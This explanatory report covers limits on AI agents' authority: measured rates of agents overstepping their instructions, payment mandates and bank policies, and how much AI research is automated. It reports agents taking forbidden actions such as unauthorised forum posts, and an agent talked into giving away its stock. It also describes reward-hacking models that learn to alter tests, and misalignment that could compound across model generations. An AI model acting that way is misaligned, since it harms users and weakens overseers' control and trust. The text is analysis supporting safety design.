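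Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing enforces them. They turned 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. The researchers built a simulated environment in which the agent could take the forbidden action, but could also complete the task without it.

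They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high.

Agents can overstep even when no attacker is involved. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking may help, or agents that ask may be more careful anyway.

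The researchers built the tasks around situations known to cause trouble, so a user shouldn't expect one in five everyday tasks to go wrong in this way. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. The result is good evidence that an instruction alone can't cap the loss an agent can cause.

Agents in the study completed about 92% of the tasks and overstepped in 19.1% of those completed runs. Since every task had a permitted solution, well-chosen permissions could have blocked the forbidden actions without making any task impossible. Real tasks may not always have one, and the owner may not know beforehand which permissions a job will need.

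### Actions that only look reversible

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

A disclosed secret fails the last condition. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop can delete its own copy of the message, but the recipient still knows the address. A backup can't undo that, so the shop has to prevent the disclosure by limiting what the agent can read or where it can send information. Payments are also hard to reverse, because a customer may not return a mistaken refund when asked.

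Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they provisionally labelled 115 as irreversible. The labels are uncertain, because one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the 536 tools with AI assistance and agreed with only 75 of the original labels. Most of the disagreements were in the direction of greater caution. The count of 115 also covers tools rather than uses, so it's compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible.

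The same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chrome and Firefox but not in Safari. So an owner who relies on an undo feature needs to test it on the system the agent will use. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that how much of a task can be reversed depends on the tools involved, so the owner can work it out before the task begins.

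### Permissions that combine

A company may reasonably let an agent read documents freely, since reading changes nothing, and may also let it send emails. Together, the two permissions let the agent send a confidential document to an outsider, even though each action passes its own check. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering.

Their remedy is to attach a list of permitted destinations to each piece of information. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. Suppose a customer's address may go to the customer and the courier, and a product description may go to anyone. A message containing both may go only to the customer and the courier. Information can lose permissions but never gain them as it passes through the agent's tools. The method works only if people label the tools correctly and the software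 can track the information as it moves.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one of the shop's agents can record that a parcel has come back, and another can change the card on a customer's account. Neither can pay anyone. But if the payment system automatically refunds the card on file once a parcel comes back, the two agents together can send money to a card of their choosing. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone, so checking each agent separately can't rule this out.

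Some permissions also carry more authority than they appear to. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve other users' requests to read it. Parisel proposes that an agent's reach include the actions of every agent it could influence.

To decide which connections matter, Parisel arranges a company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it and individual databases further down. If the lowest branch that contains two actions is D levels from the top, the distance between them is

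distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F runs from 1 for ordinary systems to 2 for the most sensitive. Actions in sales and finance have only the whole company in common, so D is 0 and the distance is at least 1/2. Two actions that share only the sales department have a D of 1 and a distance between 1/8 and 1/4. A company that sets its threshold at 0.4 would therefore examine any link between a sales agent and a finance agent, such as a shared file or a message channel, but not links within sales.

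The method draws attention to combinations of permissions that nobody would notice while approving them one by one, although a high score doesn't show that one agent can control another. A company with many connected agents may also get a long list of links to examine.

### The same mistake in many copies

A cap of $500 a day may be sensible for one shop. If 100,000 shops use copies of the same agent and every copy makes the same mistake, the shops can together lose $50 million a day.

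The average loss can hide this danger. Suppose each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of wasting its whole $500 on any day. If the copies fail independently, about ten fail each day and the shops lose about $5,000 in total. If the copies always fail together, the shops lose $50 million on one day in 10,000 and nothing on the others. The average is still $5,000 a day, but only the shared failure could overwhelm a payment company or an insurer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few kinds of agent makes such shared failures more likely.

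A shared cap on refunds from all the shops wouldn't help much. Their legitimate refunds come to about $40 million a day, so the cap would have to be higher than that, and a day of entirely mistaken refunds could fit under it. Releasing updates gradually works better for mistakes that an update causes. If only 1% of shops receive a new version at first, they can lose at most $500,000 a day while the developer looks for problems. Gradual release doesn't protect against a misleading message that reaches every shop on the same day. For that, the shops would need different agents or a way to stop all refunds quickly.

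No single shop has much reason to pay for such protection, because it can lose at most $500 a day. The developer or the payment company can more easily see the total loss across all shops.

### Widening and narrowing authority with evidence

Fixed limits waste some of a reliable agent's value, so several researchers propose limits that change with an agent's record. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority, a new agent has low transaction caps and close oversight, while one with a good reputation works with little intervention. For high-stakes work, they would grant each permission only when a task needs it and withdraw it afterwards. An agent that passes part of a job to another agent could pass on only the permissions for that part. If an agent's reputation fell suddenly, the system would automatically cancel its credentials.

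An agent's reputation can be misleading because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, the agent could improve it by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Even an honest record may not apply to harder work, as Yue found when she moved her agent from a small inbox to a large one. Similarly, a thousand correct $40 refunds are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a $5,000 claim, which is more likely to attract a skilled fraudster.

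Conditions can also change while the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* proposes that an agent's authority should depend on whether the evidence for trusting it still applies. If researchers tested a trading agent in calm markets and the markets then became turbulent, the system could lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade or restrict it to advice. When conditions recovered, the system could expand the agent's authority again, up to a ceiling set by its owner.

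This requires care with actions that are scheduled but not yet carried out. Suppose the refund agent schedules $450 of refunds for the next day, and overnight the shop discovers a fault in its parcel scanner and cuts the cap to $100. If the payment system checks only whether the agent had permission when it scheduled the refunds, it will pay all $450. The proposal numbers each version of an agent's authority and rejects any action approved under an old version, so the agent has to request permission again. Its author has tested this only with a simulated stockbroker.

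The ceiling on permissions matters more than the method of adjusting them, because a good record tends to give reviewers a reason to widen permissions at each review. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. Better models had made failures less likely, but a single failure could do more damage. If the chance of failure falls to a tenth and the possible damage rises a hundredfold, the expected loss is ten times higher.

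Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can check the combined effect of many separate grants. The shop's owner could apply the same idea by first deciding how much she can afford to lose. If that is $10,000 and the present limits allow a loss of $3,700, any permissions she adds later can increase the possible loss by at most $6,300 in total. After Christmas she could raise the cap to $1,000 a day, which would bring the maximum loss to $7,200. A cap of $1,500 a day would bring it to $10,700, which is over her limit however well the agent has performed.

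## What happens when AI agents are given money to spend?

The clothing shop could cap its refund agent's losses because it controlled the payment system. But a shopping agent spends money at businesses that have never dealt with it, from an account at a bank that may not know it exists, so several organisations have to recognise the same spending limit. Technology and payment companies have been building ways to do this since 2025.

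### One purchase, from mandate to dispute

Suppose Maya asks her shopping agent to buy a particular pair of walking boots if the price falls to £80 or less this month. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that Google published in September 2025, describes how such a purchase could work.

The process begins with a mandate, a machine-checkable record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay within stated limits. Maya's phone shows her the limits, and she signs them with a digital key. If anyone later changes her £80 limit to £800, the signature no longer matches, so a shop or bank can detect the change without trusting the agent.

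The agent also needs a credential. With Maya's card number, it could spend up to her credit limit anywhere. Her card provider can instead issue a token, a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions, such as use by one agent or at one shop.

When the price drops to £78, the agent places the order. The shop has to check that the order fits the mandate and that this is a genuine shopping agent, since other automated visitors may be testing stolen cards. The shop then signs the exact contents and price of the basket, so it can't later claim to have sold something else. The payment request goes to Maya's bank, which looks for signs of fraud, as it does with any card payment, and can still refuse. Under AP2 the bank also learns that an agent was involved and whether Maya was present.

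If the boots arrive in the wrong size, the records help show what went wrong. If the mandate specified size 39 and the basket contained size 41, the agent made the mistake. If the basket contained size 39, the shop sent the wrong box. But if Maya never mentioned a size, the records don't settle who should pay, even though every signature is valid. Like a formal statement in Lean, a mandate may not match what the person meant.

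### Where each system enforces the limit

Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for AI agents in April 2025. In May, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402, mainly so that software could pay other software small sums. In September, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol so that people could buy things inside ChatGPT.

| System | What gives the agent authority | Where the limit is enforced |
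|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | A mandate signed by the user, for one basket or for a set of conditions | The shop, payment processor and bank can check the mandate |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token for one shop, with a maximum amount and an expiry date | The payment provider, such as Stripe |
| Visa's and Mastercard's programmes | A card token tied to a particular agent | The card network and the cardholder's bank |
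| x402 | A digital wallet from which the agent can pay | The software controlling the wallet, and the wallet's balance |

These systems can work together. For example, an agent could carry an AP2 mandate and pay with a Visa token.

In an x402 payment, an agent requests data from a website, which replies with a price, perhaps one cent. The agent sends a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to keep the value of a dollar, and receives the data. No bank checks the payment, and nobody can reverse it unless the recipient cooperates. The owner can limit the loss by putting only $20 in the wallet, but a thief could take all of it within seconds.

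In the card systems, a computer outside the agent's control can enforce a limit on how much the agent spends, but it is harder to enforce a limit on what the money is for. Maya's bank can see that the agent is spending £78 at a shoe shop, but it usually can't see what is in the basket, so only the agent and the shop know whether the boots are the ones she wanted.

By late 2026 there was still no common standard for agent payments. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned of "fragmentation and walled gardens" as AI firms and payment systems develop separate protocols, and that the UK Treasury has called a trust framework for these payments a high priority. Some of the activity involves finding products rather than paying for them. The newsletter AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol as bringing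 catalogue data from retailers such as Target and Best Buy into ChatGPT. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* concludes that merchants are willing to accept agents but are waiting to be told what to prepare for.

It is hard to tell how much agents spend. If an agent types an ordinary card number into a website, the shop may record a human purchase. Payments through x402 appear on public ledgers, but the totals include transfers developers make between their own wallets as well as real purchases. The consultancy McKinsey forecast in 2025 that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of sales worldwide by 2030, but this depends on habits most shoppers have yet to form and doesn't measure current spending.

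### Approving a purchase or approving a rule

Maya could have asked the agent to find the boots and show her the basket, then approved the payment herself. With a standing mandate, she instead approves a rule in advance, and the agent decides when it applies. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, gives business examples, such as paying every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order.

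For ordinary shopping, a standing mandate to pay without approval may add little. Suppose a household makes 20 online purchases a month, each of which takes 15 minutes of searching and 20 seconds to approve. An agent that does the searching saves five hours a month. Letting it also pay without approval saves less than seven more minutes, so an agent that needs approval for each purchase still provides about 98% of the time savings.

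A standing mandate is more useful when the best time to buy may come while the user is away. Amazon's Auto Buy feature checks prices every thirty minutes and buys when the customer's conditions are met, according to AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers. An alert about a one-hour discount at four in the morning is useless to a customer who is asleep. A standing mandate also saves a company from having to approve thousands of routine invoices one by one.

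In a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort they save. A standing mandate spares the user from approving each purchase, but it also removes their last chance to notice a poor choice. Ashfords lists several ways an agent could go wrong while staying within a broad permission. It could choose a fraudulent shop because of manipulated web pages, pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or interpret old instructions differently after its developer changes the model.

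Ashfords therefore argues that consent must consist of limits a computer can apply, including maximum amounts, approved payees, an expiry date and conditions that require fresh confirmation. As with the refund agent's daily cap, the amount Maya could lose under a monthly limit depends on how soon she notices a problem and cancels the mandate.

Each limit also excludes some good purchases. A fake shop could advertise Maya's boots at £79, which is within her price limit. A list of approved shops would prevent that fraud, but it would stop the agent from buying from an honest shop she has never heard of, even one with the lowest price.

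### What agents did with other people's money

A mandate can limit how much an agent spends, but the user also needs it to spend well. Early tests with small shops were discouraging. In one, Anthropic let Claude run a vending business in its office and concluded that Claude made too many mistakes to run it successfully. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes another agent, in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, which journalists talked into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. A fixed minimum price for each item would have prevented this, though it would also have blocked some sensible discounts. A spending limit would not have prevented it, because the agent was losing money through the prices it charged.

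Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a larger experiment, in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the others for a week. People could not intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the real goods, and one person received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

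Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out those deals. In two of the four versions, each agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

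People with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, but a split like this could easily arise by chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices.

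An agent can therefore stay within its budget and still make consistently worse deals than a rival's agent. In this market, those worse deals cost people a few dollars. A company that let a weak agent negotiate with its suppliers could lose far more, through contracts that each looked reasonable. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so agents could do even worse against strangers trying to exploit them.

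Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more directly whether agents could identify what their users wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about their reading. Their agents then bargained with one another on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's.

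The agent ordered 61% of the pairs of books the same way its user did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but it is weak grounds for letting an agent choose purchases alone. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

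The researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected the results of negotiation more than the instructions did. This suggests that writing a better mandate may not give users as much control over an agent's bargaining as they hope. They may need to test the agent, or compare its deals with market prices, to find out whether it is bargaining well.

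### Who pays when the agent is wrong

UK law already covers some losses. If a criminal breaks into an account and sends money away, the bank must normally refund the customer, and the use of an AI tool doesn't make the payment legitimate. If a criminal tricks a customer into making a bank transfer, the sending and receiving payment firms share the cost equally, up to £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Freshfields warns that a similar rule for agents could expose payment firms to large total losses because agents can authorise payments so quickly.

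It is harder to decide who should bear a loss when an agent makes an honest mistake within a valid mandate. Suppose a company's agent has permission to pay a supplier, but misreads an email and pays the same £2,000 invoice twice. The company can ask for the money back, but if the supplier has gone bankrupt, someone has to bear the loss. Ashfords says users will have little reason to trust agents if they must bear every loss that their permissions technically allowed. It also says useful services may become too expensive to offer if providers must cover the cost of every unexpected result.

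Several firms may be involved in an agent's purchase, including the AI developer, the app company, the bank and the shop, and each may have a contract that makes someone else responsible. Ashfords recommends that providers keep a record of the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on and any warning signs. These records help locate errors, but they can also reveal a lot about a customer's spending or financial troubles.

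It can even be unclear who made a payment. Firms that start payments from a customer's bank account need the customer's explicit consent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard asks who has "initiated" a payment when an agent decides when to make it without a new instruction. It adds that the regulated firm would remain responsible for its system's actions. In July 2026, the British government opened a consultation on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability should change for agent payments.

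On 24 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that don't just give information but also move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A company that offers such an agent has to work out which of its activities need FCA authorisation, and calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it.

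Giving financial advice can require authorisation, so a company may need permission to offer an AI agent that gives such advice, even if the agent can't move money. This makes sense if people tend to follow advice they can't check.

Regulated firms stay responsible for AI they buy from other companies. The FCA expects them to understand how much autonomy a system has and to be able to control its risks in real time, including when markets are under stress. They also have to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank should know how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and how the customer can get help.

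The FCA asks firms to consider whether it is appropriate for banks to accept payments that an agent orders, or payments from a wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities this would create. The guidance therefore leaves a bank free to refuse such payments. It does not settle who should bear the loss from an honest mistake within a valid mandate.

More detailed rules may follow. *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in October that the FCA planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review, a report for the FCA, had said that consumers must be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority". The review also called for each agent to have an identity separate from its user's, so that a bank could tell whether the agent or the user was acting.

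### Why JPMorgan keeps outside agents out

For now, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, is blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said so on 13 October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Outside services can still read some account data, and JPMorgan is testing its own agent.

Dimon gave security as his reason. According to a Chinese-language report, 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), he said that there could be thousands of such agents and that customers who let one into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision. An agent that uses the customer's own password has every permission the customer has, like the refund agent with the owner's login, and the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The evidence that agents have already misused this access is weaker.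 EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) says that Axios reported agents reaching customer accounts and appearing to exceed their instructions, but that Reuters could not immediately verify this.

Other firms restrict agents in similar ways. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, and Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to help authorise any payment out of an account. The broker Charles Schwab is blocking agents that log in with customers' passwords, but it plans a separate connection that would let outside AI models read balances and investment research but not transfer money. Schwab, which holds the money, would thus keep the models in an advisory role whatever the customer or the agent's developer preferred.

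The banks also have a commercial reason to refuse, because they use cheap deposits to make loans. American current accounts pay average interest of about 0.1%, while some online banks and savings platforms pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the average account pays about $10 a year, compared with $400 at 4%. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could cause a kind of bank run by automatically moving customers' money to wherever it earned the most.

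Charles Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called this fear completely overblown, because customers can already move their money online in a few minutes. But they have been able to for years, and many still leave it earning almost nothing. If an adviser told them about a better rate, they might never act on it, just as Google's operators grew tired of entering the cooling system's recommendations. If so, most of the agent's value comes from having authority to move the money, and much of that value would come out of the banks' profits.

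JPMorgan has both security and commercial reasons to block outside agents, so the refusal alone can't show which matter more. A better test would be to offer agents a narrow permission to transfer money only between accounts in the same customer's name, with a daily cap and a separate credential. This would remove most of the risk of theft but still let savings leave the bank. If JPMorgan let its own agent move money but refused outside agents even this permission, the commercial explanation would be more convincing. Its own agent would still be safer in one respect, because the bank could test it and monitor everything it did.

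The refusals also show that a user can't give an agent authority over money without the bank's agreement. Maya may sign a clear mandate, but it has no effect if her bank won't accept it. Needing the bank's agreement helps limit agents' authority as long as banks gain from refusing them. It could help much less if a rival attracted the banks' customers by accepting agents.

### From shopping to treasuries and trading

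Payments are good evidence that people can grant an AI system authority in small pieces. Money comes in units that a computer can count, and banks can already refuse a payment that exceeds a limit. Many other kinds of authority have no such unit, so a company that limits an agent to £80 of spending can't limit the harm from the agent's emails in the same way.

It is less clear that the pieces can be revoked in the way people need. Maya can cancel a mandate in seconds to stop the next purchase, but recovering money the agent has already spent depends on the card company's rules, the shop's goodwill or, with a stablecoin, the recipient's honesty. She therefore still needs to cap the agent's spending at an amount she can afford to lose.

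Low transfer limits don't work for an agent that manages a company's cash. Suppose a company has £5 million in its current account and needs £1 million for the coming week's bills. An agent that moves the other £4 million to an account paying two percentage points more would earn the company an extra £80,000 a year, but a £500 limit would make it useless. The company could instead let the agent move any amount, but only between accounts in the company's own name. A thief who took control of the agent then couldn't send the money to himself.

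The agent could still lock up the cash just before payday, or put all of it in a bank that was about to fail. The company would need rules for those cases too, such as a minimum balance and a limit on the share of cash held at any one bank. The critical authority would be the ability to add an account to the approved list, which the agent doesn't need to move the money each night.

Trading is harder to restrict in this way, because a permitted trade can lose most of its value without the money going anywhere forbidden. A trader can also borrow to buy more, and so lose more than it started with. Limits on the size of an agent's positions help, but the firm that sets them sees only its own trades. If many firms' agents sell in response to the same signal, together they can push the price down and set off more selling, even if each stays within its limits.

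Somebody with authority over the whole market must therefore be able to intervene. Breeden's speech also discussed measures to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Exchanges could also make extreme speed less valuable. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and matches them all at once, although this slows price discovery. A firm could then check each order against its limits without losing the trade to a rival that was a few microseconds faster. But if the exchange held an auction every second, no person would have time to approve each order.

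## Can AI research be automated without giving AI the compute and the training code?

AI developers also have to choose whether AI systems in their own laboratories only advise or have authority to act. Their research consists of writing code, running it on thousands of specialised chips and measuring the result, so an AI system with the right permissions could do nearly all of it alone. Limits on AI authority may be hardest to keep here. A better model speeds up later research, so delaying one model also delays the ones after it, and the permissions that would remove this delay include the power to shape later models.

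### One research cycle

A language model learns by predicting its training data and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The training code controls this process by selecting the data, setting the size of each adjustment and, in reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers. A researcher who wants a model to learn more from the same computing power, or compute, might guess that the adjustments should shrink earlier in training. She changes a few lines of code, trains a small model, compares its test scores with those of a model trained the old way, and decides what to try next.

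| Step | What an AI system needs to do it alone | Cost of having a person do it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Earlier results and published papers | Fewer ideas to choose from |
| Code change | Permission to edit a copy of the training code | Hours or days of programming |
| Training run | Permission to start jobs on the chips | Waiting until somebody starts the run |
| Measurement | The trained model, or a program that tests it | A short delay if the test is automatic |
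| Next idea | The results, as soon as they exist | No long series of experiments overnight |

An AI system that only proposes experiments leaves the coding, training and measuring to people. If thinking of ideas took a fifth of a researcher's time, by Amdahl's law even instant ideas would make her only 1.25 times as fast. She would also soon have far more ideas than she could test.

Letting the system write the code helps more, but people still have to start the runs. Suppose an agent needs half an hour to think of a change, write it and examine the result, and each training run takes an hour. Working alone, it completes 16 cycles in 24 hours. If a person has to start each run and pass back the result, and each of those steps adds a half-hour wait, a cycle takes two and a half hours. Together they complete three cycles in a working day, or perhaps four if they leave a run going overnight.

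The person could approve 50 experiments at once, which works well when the ideas are independent. One researcher interviewed for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compared running many copies of Claude on different approaches to having a million horses rather than a faster car. Approving in batches helps much less when each experiment depends on the previous result.

Waiting for a person's approval slows the final training run of a large model far less than it slows small experiments, which an agent could otherwise repeat all night. If the run lasts 60 days, a day's wait adds less than 2% to the total time. A large run is also where a mistake would do the most harm.

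### Why access to training code is critical

A model might learn programming by reinforcement learning, with a scoring program that gives it a point whenever its code passes a set of tests. If an agent tidied up the scoring program and accidentally removed the check for whether the model had altered the tests, models trained afterwards would learn that altering tests earns points, and they might cheat in other work as well. Every customer would then use a copy of the same model.

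The company can retrain a flawed model once it notices the flaw, but by then the model may have written part of the training code for its successor. The Decoder reports Anthropic's concern that, if AI systems fully designed their own successors, rare cases of misalignment (behaviour contrary to what the developers intended) could compound across generations. A fault that appears in one task in 1,000 and doubles in frequency with each generation would appear in about one in 30 after five generations. Nobody knows whether faults would grow like this or each generation would help to remove them.

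Confining the agent gives less protection in AI research than it did with Claude's attack on HAWK, which anyone could test. A researcher can just as easily measure whether a change makes training 5% faster, but that shows little about how the resulting model will behave in rare situations. If she adopts the change because the speed test went well, she is taking advice she has only partly checked.

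### How far Anthropic has handed over the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages of handing over coding to AI. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic said that its systems could not yet design and train their successors on their own.

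The change has been quick. In August 2025, more than half of the 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They kept the high-level design and mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company adopted, up from less than 10% before February 2025, according to 智东西's Chinese-language report *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026). In October 2026, Infobae cited Anthropic's securities filing in reporting that the share had passed 90% in September.

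The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third quarter. Research is unlikely to have also sped up more than fivefold in three months. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold increase meant for productivity. If each line was worth as much as before, every model he tried implied that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

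A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that other work can limit the gain, much as in Amdahl's law. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each takes half of a researcher's time, she can use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests either that researchers are substituting code for some of the other work, for example by testing many ideas instead of thinking hard about one, or that much of the extra code is worth little.

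The evidence about the other steps is more direct. Anthropic took difficult points from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because these points were difficult, the researchers may have chosen less well than they usually do. In a separate experiment on an AI safety problem, agents proposed the hypotheses and ran all the tests. They closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

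METR gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. But METR also found that Mythos Preview was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, according to *METR*, a summary on Hugo Bowne's website. A person reviewing the model's conclusions could add a good deal, even if reviewing its code adds little.

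In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. A system can lead a project without permission to start a large training run, so the 26% doesn't measure how much authority Claude holds. But the increase shows that leaving the direction of research to people increasingly means keeping AI from work it can do.

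Some outsiders were unimpressed by Anthropic's earlier figures. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, and that he saw no real cause for concern.

### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives better evidence, because it measures the models the research produced. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

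METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, this index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. The results also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

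METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the material was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help outsiders judge how much a limit on compute or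 permissions would slow the work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If better methods alone doubled the overall pace, they must have been arriving roughly two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

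rate of new methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, finding new methods at two to three times the rate takes four to nine times as much labour. New methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

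Better ideas from an adviser don't let people write code, start runs and read results ten times as fast. If Cotra is roughly right, a laboratory that limited AI to proposing experiments would lose most of this speedup.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI deserves less of the credit. He uses a similar model:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

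If AI lets researchers test many more ideas, their company has a strong reason to give them more compute. When labour and compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the growth. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic might not have bought so much extra compute without AI to use it, so AI and compute partly overlap as explanations. Tadepalli's argument makes compute a more promising thing to control for someone who wants to slow or limit automated research.

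### The threshold that Anthropic met

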